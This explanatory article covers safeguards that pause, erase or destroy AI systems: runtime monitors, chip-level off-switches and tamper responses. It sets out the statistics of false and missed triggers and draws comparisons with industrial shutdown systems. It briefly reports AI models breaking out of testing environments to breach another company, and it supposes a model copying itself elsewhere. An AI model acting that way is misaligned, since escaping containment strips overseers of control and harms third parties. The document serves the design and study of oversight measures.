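# Safeguards that disable or destroy AI systems, and the cost of false triggers

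## What destructive safeguards are and how they misfire

A destructive safeguard is a protective mechanism that disables, erases or damages the system it guards. Industry has long used such mechanisms to shut down chemical plants and stop trains. Engineers now build or propose them for AI, such as monitors that halt a model in the middle of a task, chips that stop computing when a permission expires, and enclosures that wreck the hardware inside when someone breaks in. All of them can trigger when nothing is wrong. On 18 April 2018, a fire-suppression system near Stockholm released inert gas into a server room rented by the stock-exchange operator Nasdaq, although there was no fire. The whistle of the escaping gas destroyed disk drives in the servers.

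Trading stopped until shortly after 2 p.m. on exchanges in seven cities, and Sweden's National Debt Office had to postpone a bond auction, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Reviews Nordic Shutdown as Regulators Question Backups* (2018). Janita (2018) reported in *Nasdaq operated stock exchanges in Europe halted by fire extinguisher sound* that the room held hundreds of servers and Sweden did not have enough in stock to replace them, so Nasdaq flew new ones in. Loud noise shakes a disk drive's case and pushes its read/write heads off the data tracks. Quartz cites tests in which some drives began to have problems at 110 decibels, while a gas discharge can exceed 130.

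The same thing had happened in Bucharest in September 2016, though there ING Bank's staff released the gas on purpose, as a drill. It ruined dozens of drives and cut customers off from their cards and online accounts for ten hours. "The drill went as designed, but we had collateral damage", a spokeswoman told Motherboard. The BBC's *Fire drill knocks ING bank's data centre offline* also mentions a case in Sydney in 2014, where several disks failed after a discharge that put out a real fire. The noise can damage disks whether the gas is released because of a fire, a drill or a mistake, but in a fire the gas can also put the fire out.

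### The four parts

Any safeguard of this type has four parts: a sensor, a decision rule that determines from the sensor's readings whether to act, an action, and a recovery, which is whatever it takes to get the guarded system working again. In the Nasdaq case, the sensors were smoke detectors, the action was releasing the gas, and the recovery involved a backup site and a shipment of servers. The recovery accounted for much of the lost trading day because Nasdaq had to check every system at the backup site before it could reopen the markets. The Finnish regulator wanted to know why that took so long.

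The AI company OpenAI runs a safeguard with the same parts. In July 2026 its models broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then rebuilt its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new system. Its sensors are classifiers, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to take the safeguard's action, pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. For recovery, OpenAI reviewed its halted research workloads one at a time after the breach. Some resumed under new controls,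 and many were still waiting in mid-August.

If there is still doubt when the 30 minutes run out, this design defaults to stopping. A company could use the same classifiers with the opposite default, which would interrupt harmless work less often but let more dangerous work continue.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A tripwire is a preset sign of danger that sets off an alarm or a halt when detected. Software developers use the term for safeguards on AI agents, which are programs in which a model takes actions such as running code or issuing refunds. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes checks that read an agent's inputs and outputs and halt execution as soon as a tripwire triggers. By default, the checks on incoming requests run alongside the model to save time, so the agent may already have used some of its tools before the halt.

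A dead-man switch acts when an expected signal fails to arrive. Locomotives have one called an "alerter", which the US Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines as a device that monitors the engineer's use of the controls. If nothing changes for a set time, it sounds and flashes a series of alarms, and if the engineer still does not respond, it applies the brakes. For AI chips, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of tiny circuits on each chip, each of which lets its part of the chip work only if it has recently received authorisation. He proposes this because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that sits in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. With his design, the chip stops when signals no longer reach it, so a broken cable could also stop it.

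A usage counter holds an allowance of permitted operations that shrinks with use, and it blocks further use at zero. In the design of *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), the chip's owner obtains licences, which are cryptographically signed messages from a regulator. Each licence adds to the chip's allowance, and each tick of the chip's clock subtracts from it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead of clock ticks, and shutting the chip down or severely slowing it when the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the general design as licences, meters and "throttling actions", and cites a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. A usage counter can also serve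 as a dead-man switch, as it does in Petrie's circuits. Their counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a power cut alone would leave the chip idle until new licences arrived.

A tamper response is meant to trigger when someone physically interferes with the device, such as by opening the case, cutting a protective mesh, or disturbing the voltage to make a circuit skip a security check. The response can range from fairly mild to the most severe action any safeguard takes. At the mild end, Petrie suggests voltage-attack detectors that would only reset the usage counter.

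### From an alert to destruction

The kinds differ in what they watch for, and any of them can be connected to a mild action or a severe one.

| Action | What happens | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | People get a warning and the system keeps running | Nothing needs undoing |
| Slow down | The system runs at reduced speed or under a spending limit | Lifting the limit |
| Pause | Work stops and its state stays in storage | Permission to resume |
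| Lock | The system refuses to work without a new credential or licence | A valid key or licence |
| Erase | The device deletes its keys or its data | A copy elsewhere, if there is one |
| Physically destroy | The device wrecks its own components | Buying new hardware |

Most of what businesses now sell or recommend for AI agents sits in the upper half of the table. TechTarget's guide to AI "kill switches" describes slowdowns, quarantines that suspend one thread of work without crashing the rest, and hard stops that cut connections and revoke the agent's credentials. A safeguard's scope matters as well as its severity. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software firm MuleSoft sells a switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A false trigger that locks an account is much more disruptive than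 one that locks a session. At the other end of the table, erasure usually means zeroization, which deletes secret keys so that nobody can read the data they protect. Physical destruction remains mostly a proposal for AI hardware. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered possible methods, including tiny pyrotechnic devices and layers of nanothermite, a fast-burning metal powder.

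Recovery stops being possible roughly between "lock" and "erase". A locked system is intact and can be reopened with a key, but no permission can restore what has been erased. The boundary is less firm than the table suggests. A lock is reversible only as long as the key exists. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authorisation keys would permanently disable the chips, so he recommends keeping backups in several places. Erasure only delays an owner who has a second copy. Designers can also misjudge which side of the boundary their safeguard falls on. The Register's *Noise from blast of gas destroys Digiplex data depot disk drives* (2018) reports that the supplier of the gas system in the Nasdaq room described it as "safe for personnel and equipment". The nozzles also had silencers, so on paper the discharge was closer to a pause than to destruction.

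### False triggers and missed triggers

A safeguard can fail by firing when there is no danger, which is a false trigger (engineers in industry call it a spurious trip), or by not firing when there is danger, which is a missed trigger. The Hugging Face breach followed missed triggers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws.

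With a given detector, reducing false alarms means missing more real dangers, and vice versa. Suppose a monitor scores every agent session for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 100. Harmless sessions mostly score low but occasionally reach 70, while dangerous sessions mostly score high but occasionally score only 50. If the operator halts everything above 75, no harmless session is stopped, but every dangerous session between 50 and 75 gets through. If the operator lowers the threshold to 45, the monitor catches all the dangerous sessions but also halts the harmless ones that scored between 45 and 70. No threshold avoids both errors, because the two groups overlap. Only a detector that separates the groups better can reduce both. Until one is built, the operator has to choose which error to make more often, and that choice depends on how much harm each error does and how common the danger is.

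Adding hardware can involve the same trade-off. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, teaching material by the Norwegian reliability engineers Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a pipeline with two shutdown valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow. The second valve is there in case the first sticks open, but it also makes a false shutdown more likely, because it too might close for no reason.

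### When stopping is not safe

False triggers can cause harm as well as lost time. People often defend them by calling the safeguard "fail-safe", meaning that if something breaks, the system goes to a harmless state and the worst outcome is lost time. The international safety standard IEC 61508 likewise classes a false firing as a "safe failure". This reasoning holds only if the stopped state is safe. An airbag that inflates while the car is moving normally may cause a crash. Lundteigen and Rausand give that example, and add that even an uneventful false shutdown stresses equipment and forces a restart, during which hazardous events are more likely.

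A slower misfire disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud service on 29 September 2017. Gas escaped by accident during routine maintenance of a fire-suppression system at a European data centre, and the air-handling units shut down, "as they are supposed to" (Darrow, 2017, *How a Fire Alarm Caused a Glitch for Microsoft’s Azure Cloud*). Stopping the fans makes sense in a fire, but there was no fire, and the running servers heated the room until some machines switched themselves off, as Data Center Dynamics recounted. These shutdowns were correct responses to a real danger that the false trigger had created. Customers had trouble reaching some services for almost seven hours.

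Safeguards that halt AI agents raise a milder version of this problem. Stopping an agent halfway through moving money or editing a database may leave things worse than if it had finished or never begun, whereas stopping a chatbot mid-sentence does little harm. TechTarget's guide therefore recommends having a way to roll back half-completed transactions.

The word "fail-safe" can also mislead, because software developers sometimes use it to mean the opposite of what other engineers mean. An engineer at a chemical plant would expect a fail-safe option to stop the process. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for a library of safety checks, "fail-safe mode" is the default and means that if a check crashes, the application carries on as though the check had found nothing. The stricter setting, which raises an error, is called "fail-secure". For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells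 developers to "fail closed", which means blocking the action if the reviewer does not answer in time. It helps to find out what a product does when its own check breaks before relying on the label.

### Why safeguards fire at the wrong time

Sometimes a safeguard misfires because a detector drifts or a wire shorts, producing a reading that looks like danger. Many industrial systems are also designed to shut down when they detect a fault in their own circuits, since a safeguard that might be broken can't be relied on. The plant's operators then lose production because of a defect in the safety equipment.

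A sensor in perfect working order can still respond to harmless events. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish two cases. A flame detector may mistake a reflection of the sun for a fire, or it may respond to a welder's torch, which is a real flame that nobody needs to put out. Better optics might fix the first problem but not the second, because the detector has correctly found a flame and needs outside information that welding is under way. A monitor that looks for hacking will have this second problem with an AI agent that a company uses to test its own defences.

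Broken communication mostly affects dead-man switches and other safeguards that require regular permission for a system to keep running. Petrie lists a severed network link among the threats to his design and proposes licences that stay valid for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. TechTarget advises that an agent should enter a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with its kill switch. This keeps the agent from operating freely while the kill switch can't reach it, but it also means that any network fault could cause a false trigger.

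People make mistakes too, both while they operate a safeguard and while they write it. The Azure discharge happened under the hands of a maintenance crew. A team with 30 minutes to clear an alarm will sometimes pause honest work because the evidence did not come together in time. And the sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails* contains a small, perfect specimen of the design error. The example is a customer-service agent with a tripwire that should catch pupils who want their maths homework done, but the condition is the wrong way round. As written, it would halt every conversation except the ones about homework. (*Guardrails and human review* has the same example with the condition the right way round.)

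The last cause is deliberate provocation. Someone who wants a system out of action may find it easier to set off its safeguard than to attack the system directly, because the safeguard is built to disable it. One of Petrie's security goals is that attackers must not be able to use the circuits that block unauthorised use to block the legitimate owner.

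## The arithmetic of false triggers and when acting is worth the cost

When a danger is rare, most alarms about it are false, even if the detector is good. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs of its AI agents in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its monitor flags 95% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones. That makes about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so less than 1% of the alarms are true.

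The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let b be the base rate (how common the danger is among all runs), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The chance p that an alarm is true is then

p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The numerator is the share of all runs that are both dangerous and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, dangerous or not. In the example, p = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%.

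Catching every dangerous run would raise p only to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) makes the same point about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 could flag at most one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be true. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep its false-alarm rate that low and still catch most intrusions.

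### Base rates in tests and in use

Published tests of AI monitors can overstate how well they would work in use, because bad runs are far more common in test sets than in real work. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the agents' runs failed, and at least 97% of the detector's flags were correct. The paper calculates that under more realistic conditions, with a 10% false-alarm rate, 25% of flags would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

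The choice of base rate can decide whether a monitor looks usable. *StepShield* (2026) reports on a language model that judges whether agents have gone rogue. It catches 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts are true "at realistic base rates", which the paper takes to mean that 8.1% of runs are rogue. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions, also assumes 8%. That rate may be fair for minor misbehaviour, but a company would presumably stop using agents that attempted something catastrophic in one run out of 12. If one run in 10,000 were dangerous, about one in 600 of the StepShield judge's alerts would be right. The share of true alerts can be even lower in ordinary computer security. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026)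 cites one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

A monitor that checks the same run many times has many chances to misfire. If each check has false-alarm rate f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks. Real checks of one task tend to give similar results, and without independence the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. OpenAI's classifiers check every token. If each check had an independent one-in-a-million chance of misfiring, a run of 100,000 tokens would set off a false alarm almost 10% of the time, which is a good reason to send alerts to a second stage before anyone halts the run.

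The false-alarm rate is also hard to know in advance. Gao set thresholds that should have flagged 10% of safe cases in a test involving hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, but they flagged 18.7% to 20%. Being 95% confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same confidence in Axelsson's rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases. Most operators will therefore have only a rough idea of p.

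### When to act

A low p does not mean that an alarm is worthless. Let L be the harm that acting averts if the alarm is true, after subtracting the cost of the action itself, and let C be the cost of acting if the alarm is false. Acting is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Suppose a dangerous run would do $1 billion of harm. If erasing the system by mistake costs $20 million, erasing is worthwhile only when p exceeds about 2%. If pausing it by mistake costs $50,000, a p of 0.005% is enough to justify a pause. The alarm in the example has a p of 0.94%, which is high enough for pausing but too low for erasing. Over the year, erasing on every alarm would avert about $9.5 billion of harm but waste $20 billion. Pausing on every alarm would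 avert the same harm and waste $50 million, provided that a pause stops the danger completely.

The base rate of dangerous runs, 0.01%, is already above the threshold for a pause, so a company without a monitor should pause and inspect every run. Much of the monitor's value here comes from letting the company skip the pause for runs that raise no alarm, since these have only a 0.0005% chance of being dangerous.

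In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan apply this reasoning to medicine, aircraft inspection and other fields. In one example, on breast-cancer screening, doctors who follow up when the chance of cancer is above 5% might find 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might find 95% and alarm 50%. Swets and colleagues add that when several actions of increasing severity are available, each can have its own threshold. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for instance, sets a low threshold for a mild action.

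Sometimes the best response to an alarm is to do nothing. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is true for simulated robot arms, whose monitors can stop an attempt that seems to be failing and start again. Stopping a failed attempt early saves a little time, while stopping a good one means a reset and a whole new attempt. With 11% to 14% of attempts failing, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful attempts. For one real monitor the limit was about 1%, but it interrupted 7%, so the robot would have done better without it.

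The researchers then had the same alarms trigger a short scripted recovery movement, a milder response than the reset. The excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but none of the monitors clearly did better than leaving the robot alone. With a deliberately weakened robot that failed in 34% of attempts, one monitor did save a little. A failure in these simulations wasted only time, so L was small. L would be larger for a robot that could injure someone, which would change the calculation.

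### What erasing adds to a pause

The 2% threshold for erasure comes from comparing erasing with doing nothing. If the operator could also pause the system, erasing should be compared with pausing. Erasing costs $19.95 million more than pausing when the alarm is false, and only the harm that a pause would fail to stop can justify that extra cost. The same formula applies, with the extra cost in place of C and the extra harm averted in place of L.

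| Share of the $1 billion harm that a pause stops | Extra harm that erasing averts | p needed to prefer erasing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 2% |
| 50% | $500 million | 4% |
| 90% | $100 million | 17% |
| 99% | $10 million | 67% |

At the example's p of 0.94%, erasing would be the better choice only if it averted $2.1 billion more harm than pausing. This is more than the total harm in the example, so that one alarm could not justify erasing even if a pause prevented none of the harm.

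### A second check

Better evidence can change whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile. Before any alarm, the odds that a run is dangerous are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 95 here. A second check with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, multiplies them by 95 again and brings p to about 47%. Counting cases gives the same result, since the second check confirms about 9 of the 9.5 true alarms and only 10 of the 1,000 false ones. If the company requires both checks to agree, it will miss, on average, half a dangerous run a year that the first check had caught.

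At 47%, erasing is much better than doing nothing. Pausing remains the better choice only if it would prevent almost 98% of the harm, leaving less than about $22 million.

All of this depends on the checks being independent, and they often won't be. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 false alarms come from authorised security tests, which look like attacks to both checks. The second check clears nearly all of the other 800 but confirms these 200, leaving about 208 false alarms alongside 9 true ones. Now p is about 4%. If the second check is simply a copy of the first, it adds nothing and p stays below 1%. Swets and colleagues warn about this in general terms: counting the same information twice "would artificially double its impact". Two monitors built on the same language model, or trained on the same examples, could easily have such a blind spot. (Industrial engineers have formulas for shared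 faults among sensors that vote on a shutdown.)

A company that overlooked the shared blind spot would put the probability that the alarm was real at 47% when it was 4%. Even 4% is above the 2% threshold, so erasing the system still looks better than doing nothing. Erasing would be better than pausing only if a pause left at least about $460 million of harm.

### The value of waiting

A company that pauses a system, rather than permanently erasing it, can still choose to erase it later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." Here it comes from what the company might learn during the pause.

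Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient now and testing first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the chance of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth its cost and risk only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

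The same method works for the invented example. Suppose pausing a flagged run costs the company $50,000 and keeps the run from doing any harm while paused. The company then carries out the second, independent check, erasing the system if the check confirms the danger and resuming the run if it doesn't. Checking first is the best policy for any p between about 0.03% and 28%. Below that range, the pause isn't worth its cost. Above it, the main worry is that the check will wrongly clear a dangerous run, which it does 5% of the time. After the first alarm, p is 0.94%, well inside the range.

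Waiting is worth less if harm can occur before the check is complete. If one dangerous run in ten did all its harm before then, the upper threshold would drop from 28% to about 12%. Waiting is worth nothing if nobody investigates in the meantime, or if no finding would change the decision.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma in computer security. Hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to the alarms.

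### Alarm fatigue

These calculations assume that people respond to the thousandth alarm as they did to the first, but Axelsson suspected they would not. At 100 false alarms a day in his imaginary office, only about 2% of alarms would be true, "by which time no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

Hospitals have had this problem for years and call it alarm fatigue. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, between 86% and 99.5% of bedside monitor alarms are false, and intensive care nurses face an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignore them or turn them off. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* cites 98 alarm-related incidents that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported for 2009 to 2012. Patients died in 80 of them. The harm is real, but without a count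 of the patients whom alarms saved, it is unclear whether fewer alarms would have been better overall. One intensive care unit tried new default settings and staff training, but *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that these measures were not enough.

Some excess of false alarms can be worth having, however. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes research on people who work alongside an imperfect alerting system while doing another task. Systems prone to missing events hurt performance, while a setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. That ratio is still much lower than in the invented example, where the monitor raises about 2,000 false alarms for each danger it misses.

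The owners of a safeguard that erases automatically can still remove it, even though they can't ignore its alarms. Suppose the company in the example connects its monitor directly to an eraser and would remove the safeguard after five false erasures. The chance that any of the first five alarms is true is under 5%, so the company would almost certainly remove the safeguard before it had stopped a single dangerous run.

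### If the loss has no limit

The threshold formula seems to break down when L has no limit, as with human extinction. As L grows, C/(C + L) approaches zero, so any alarm seems to justify destruction. Putting a dollar value on the catastrophe hardly helps. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, L is $80 quadrillion, and a $20 million erasure is justified once p exceeds about one in four billion.

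Taken literally, this argument makes the alarm irrelevant. Runs that raise no alarm also have some chance of being dangerous, 0.0005% in the example, so the company would have to erase those too. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how far moral stakes should change the standard of proof in science, argue that setting a threshold requires knowing the base rate as well as the stakes. Someone who fears extinction might accept the conclusion and say that the company shouldn't run such systems at all. That position is coherent, but it gives no reason to connect a monitor to an eraser.

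A better reply is based on alarm fatigue. If the company abandons an eraser after five false alarms, it then has no protection. It might keep a monitor that only pauses runs and catches 95% of the dangerous ones, so the eraser leaves a greater chance of catastrophe. This reply works however large L is, because it compares two chances of catastrophe and doesn't involve money. It fails if the owner can't remove the safeguard, for instance because a regulator or chip maker controls it. It also fails for a decision that will never come up again.

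Erasing a system could also kill people if it helps to run hospitals, or let a catastrophe happen if it defends against attacks. In such cases, C may be as unlimited as L, and the operator has to estimate both probabilities before the formula is useful. For an ordinary training run, however, a false erasure mostly wastes money and time, and an unlimited L will always outweigh that loss.

The remaining reply, that a pause averts most of the harm, is convincing for a $1 billion harm, as the table above shows, but not for much larger ones. If the loss is unlimited, the 1% that a pause doesn't stop is unlimited too. Even for finite losses, if p is 0.94% and a pause stops 99% of the harm, erasing becomes the better choice once L exceeds about $210 billion, which is less than some wars and pandemics have cost.

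For harms on that scale, whether to erase a model or only pause it depends on what could still go wrong during a pause and whether erasing would prevent it. If a dangerous model has already copied itself to other machines, erasing the original may achieve little more than pausing it. Erasing helps more when a server is stolen, because a thief can take a paused machine apart and extract the model, but can't read it once the encryption keys are gone.

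## False shutdowns in industrial safety systems

Few operators of AI monitors know how often their alarms will be false. Operators of oil platforms, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have relied on automatic shutdown systems for decades and have counted many of the false shutdowns.

Engineers call such a system a safety-instrumented system. It has three parts: sensors, a "logic solver" (usually a small industrial computer), and the valves, motors or circuit breakers that carry out the shutdown. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline whose far end can withstand only 48 bar. Three sensors measure the pressure. If at least two read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow.

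Industrial safety systems are meant to bring a plant to a safe state, which for oil and gas normally means stopped. Designers usually want a loss of power to have the same effect, so they fit valves with springs that close them when the power fails. A sensor that detects a fault in itself may send a reading outside the valid range, which marks the reading as unreliable. As a result, a power cut or a lost signal can stop a plant that is running safely. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the extra false shutdowns as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production.

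Other systems have a different safe state. Lundteigen's examples include aircraft, which must keep flying until they reach an airport, and nuclear plants, which must keep pumping cooling water. Some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let the reaction run out of control. If no single state is safe in every situation, she advises choosing the one that suits the most critical situation.

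Plants also match the response to the severity of the danger. A sensor often triggers only an alarm at one threshold and a shutdown at a higher one. On an offshore platform, a process shutdown closes valves and stops machines but leaves the power on. An emergency shutdown can also cut the main power, and at the most severe level it eventually disconnects the backup batteries.

### Where false shutdowns come from

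Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events that people often treat as one. A spurious operation is a single part acting without cause, such as one sensor reporting high pressure when the pressure is normal. A spurious trip happens when enough parts do this for the system to carry out its safety function. A spurious shutdown is a partial or complete stop of the plant when there is no danger. In Ye's pipeline, one false pressure reading has no effect, but one valve closing by itself stops the flow.

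Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the rate of spurious trips by adding the rates from three sources. The first is internal faults that make a part act when it shouldn't. The second is false demands, such as a welder's torch setting off a working flame detector. The third is dangerous faults, which would keep a part from responding to a real danger, when the system detects them and shuts down as a precaution.

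Extra sensors can guard against internal faults, but they do much less to prevent false demands. For example, three flame detectors pointed at the same torch will all correctly detect a flame.

### How voting changes both errors

In k-out-of-n voting, the system acts when at least k of its n sensors agree. Let λ be the rate at which one sensor gives a false signal because of an internal fault. If k is 1, any sensor can stop the plant, so the false-trip rate is nλ. If k is 2 or more, Lundteigen and Rausand's approximation is

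rate ≈ n · C(n−1, k−1) · [(1 − β)λ]ᵏ · rᵏ⁻¹ + βλ

Here r is the average time to repair a faulty sensor, and β is the share of faults that have a common cause. In this model, a common-cause fault makes all the sensors fail together, for instance because a technician calibrated every one of them wrongly. C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 sensors from n − 1.

In the formula, n(1 − β)λ is the rate at which any one of the n sensors develops an independent fault. The plant then trips only if k − 1 of the other sensors also fail before someone repairs the first, and each has a chance of about (1 − β)λr of doing so. The last term, βλ, adds the common-cause faults, which trip the plant immediately.

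Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in 20 years on average (λ = 0.05 a year), 5% of faults have a common cause and a repair takes 24 hours. A plant with one sensor then has a false trip about once in 20 years, and a plant with two sensors that can each stop it has one about every 10 years. With two-out-of-three voting, independent faults cause about 0.00004 trips a year and common causes add 0.0025, so the plant has a false trip about once in 390 years. Common causes account for more than 98% of those trips. Without them, a false trip would happen about once in 24,000 years.

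Formulas for common causes differ. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's comparison, the Norwegian oil industry's PDS method doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting, which would shorten the interval to about 200 years.

Voting also affects missed triggers. Let h be the rate at which a sensor develops a hidden fault that would keep it from responding to danger, and T the time between the tests that would reveal such a fault. Ye gives the chance that the group fails when a real danger arises as

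chance ≈ n! / [(k−1)! (n−k+2)!] · [(1 − β)hT]ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ + βhT/2

The symbol n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. When all n sensors must agree, β is set to zero because a single fault is enough to block the group. For one sensor, the formula reduces to hT/2 because a fault that begins at a random moment between tests stays hidden for half the interval on average.

The table uses the same false-signal rate, common-cause share and repair time as before. It also assumes that each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and that the plant tests every sensor once a year.

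| Voting | Average time between false trips | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 20 years | 1 in 100 |
| One out of two | 10 years | 1 in 1,600 |
| One out of three | 7 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two out of two | 400 years | 1 in 50 |
| Two out of three | 390 years | 1 in 1,200 |

Adding a second sensor and letting either one stop the plant makes misses 16 times rarer but doubles the false trips. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false trips but doubles the misses, because one stuck sensor can block the shutdown. Two-out-of-three voting requires a third sensor, but it keeps both misses and false trips low because it can withstand either one false signal or one stuck sensor. In general, a system that shuts down when k of its n sensors signal can tolerate k − 1 false signals or n − k stuck sensors.

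How much voting saves depends on how often real dangers arise and how much each error costs. Suppose a real danger arises once in 10 years, a miss costs $100 million and a false trip costs $1 million. Misses and false trips together would then cost an average of $150,000 a year with one sensor, about $106,000 with one-out-of-two voting, about $203,000 with two-out-of-two and about $11,000 with two-out-of-three.

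The two-out-of-two figures also leave out detected dangerous faults. A two-out-of-two group can't work with one sensor broken, so a plant that shuts down whenever it loses its protection must stop every time a self-test finds a dangerous fault in either sensor. If each sensor had one such fault every 20 years, these faults alone would stop the plant every 10 years, as often as with one-out-of-two voting. A two-out-of-three group can keep working while someone repairs the broken sensor.

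Careful voting among the sensors is also of little use if the rest of the system produces false signals. If every part in Ye's pipeline had the example's false-signal rate, the two valves would cause a false trip every 10 years and the single logic solver one every 20. With the sensors included, the system would have one false trip every six and a half years, and better sensors would barely change that rate.

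### Common causes in the field

For a long time, engineers in the oil and gas industry took values for β from expert judgement and from nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six oil and gas installations to see how often similar parts had failed for the same reason within a limited time. They recommend values from 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, where the industry's data handbook had used 5% to 7%. For sensors that measure pressure, temperature, level and flow, the recommended value is 15%, up from 6%. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment, while others had far more than expected.

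With β at 15% instead of 5%, the two-out-of-three group in the table would miss one real danger in 560, about twice as many. The effect on false trips is less certain, because the study covered only hidden faults that keep a device from responding. Lundteigen and Rausand warn against using the same β for missed dangers and false trips. A stuck actuator, for example, can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close by accident. If 15% also applied to false trips, the plant would have one about every 130 years rather than every 390.

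The basic failure rates need similar caution. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, found that manufacturers often claimed rates at least ten times lower than operators had experienced. One reason is that manufacturers tend to leave out failures caused by poor installation, maintenance or use. They don't regard these failures as their responsibility, but the failures still occur in plants.

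### Why a "safe failure" can do harm

The international standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety function. Ye reports that engineers often ignore this requirement. They focus on the chance of missing a real danger, for which the standards set numerical targets. Neither IEC 61511 nor the more general IEC 61508 provides a formula for false trips.

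The targets for missed dangers come in four "safety integrity levels". A level 1 function may miss up to one real danger in 10, while a level 4 function must miss fewer than one in 10,000. Lundteigen points out that a higher level isn't always safer overall, because a level 4 system may stop production more often, which has its own side effects. Process plants usually rely on several independent systems at levels 1 and 2.

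IEC 61508 classifies a fault that causes a false trip as a "safe failure". This makes sense when the only question is whether the safety function will work, but it can give a poor design a good score. *Effect of Safe Failures on the Reliability of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2008) explains that engineers use the *safe failure fraction*, the share of a device's failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected, to decide how many extra channels a function needs. Suppose a valve has one undetected dangerous failure and one false closure per century. Its safe failure fraction is 50%. A valve with the same dangerous failure rate but nine false closures per century scores 90%, although it is no more likely to close in an emergency and stops the plant nine times as often.

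Besides straining equipment and creating restart hazards, a false trip may force an oil or gas plant to burn off gas. It also requires people to investigate and reset equipment, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. The most serious effect may be that operators stop trusting the safety function. Ye warns that they may then bypass it, temporarily or permanently.

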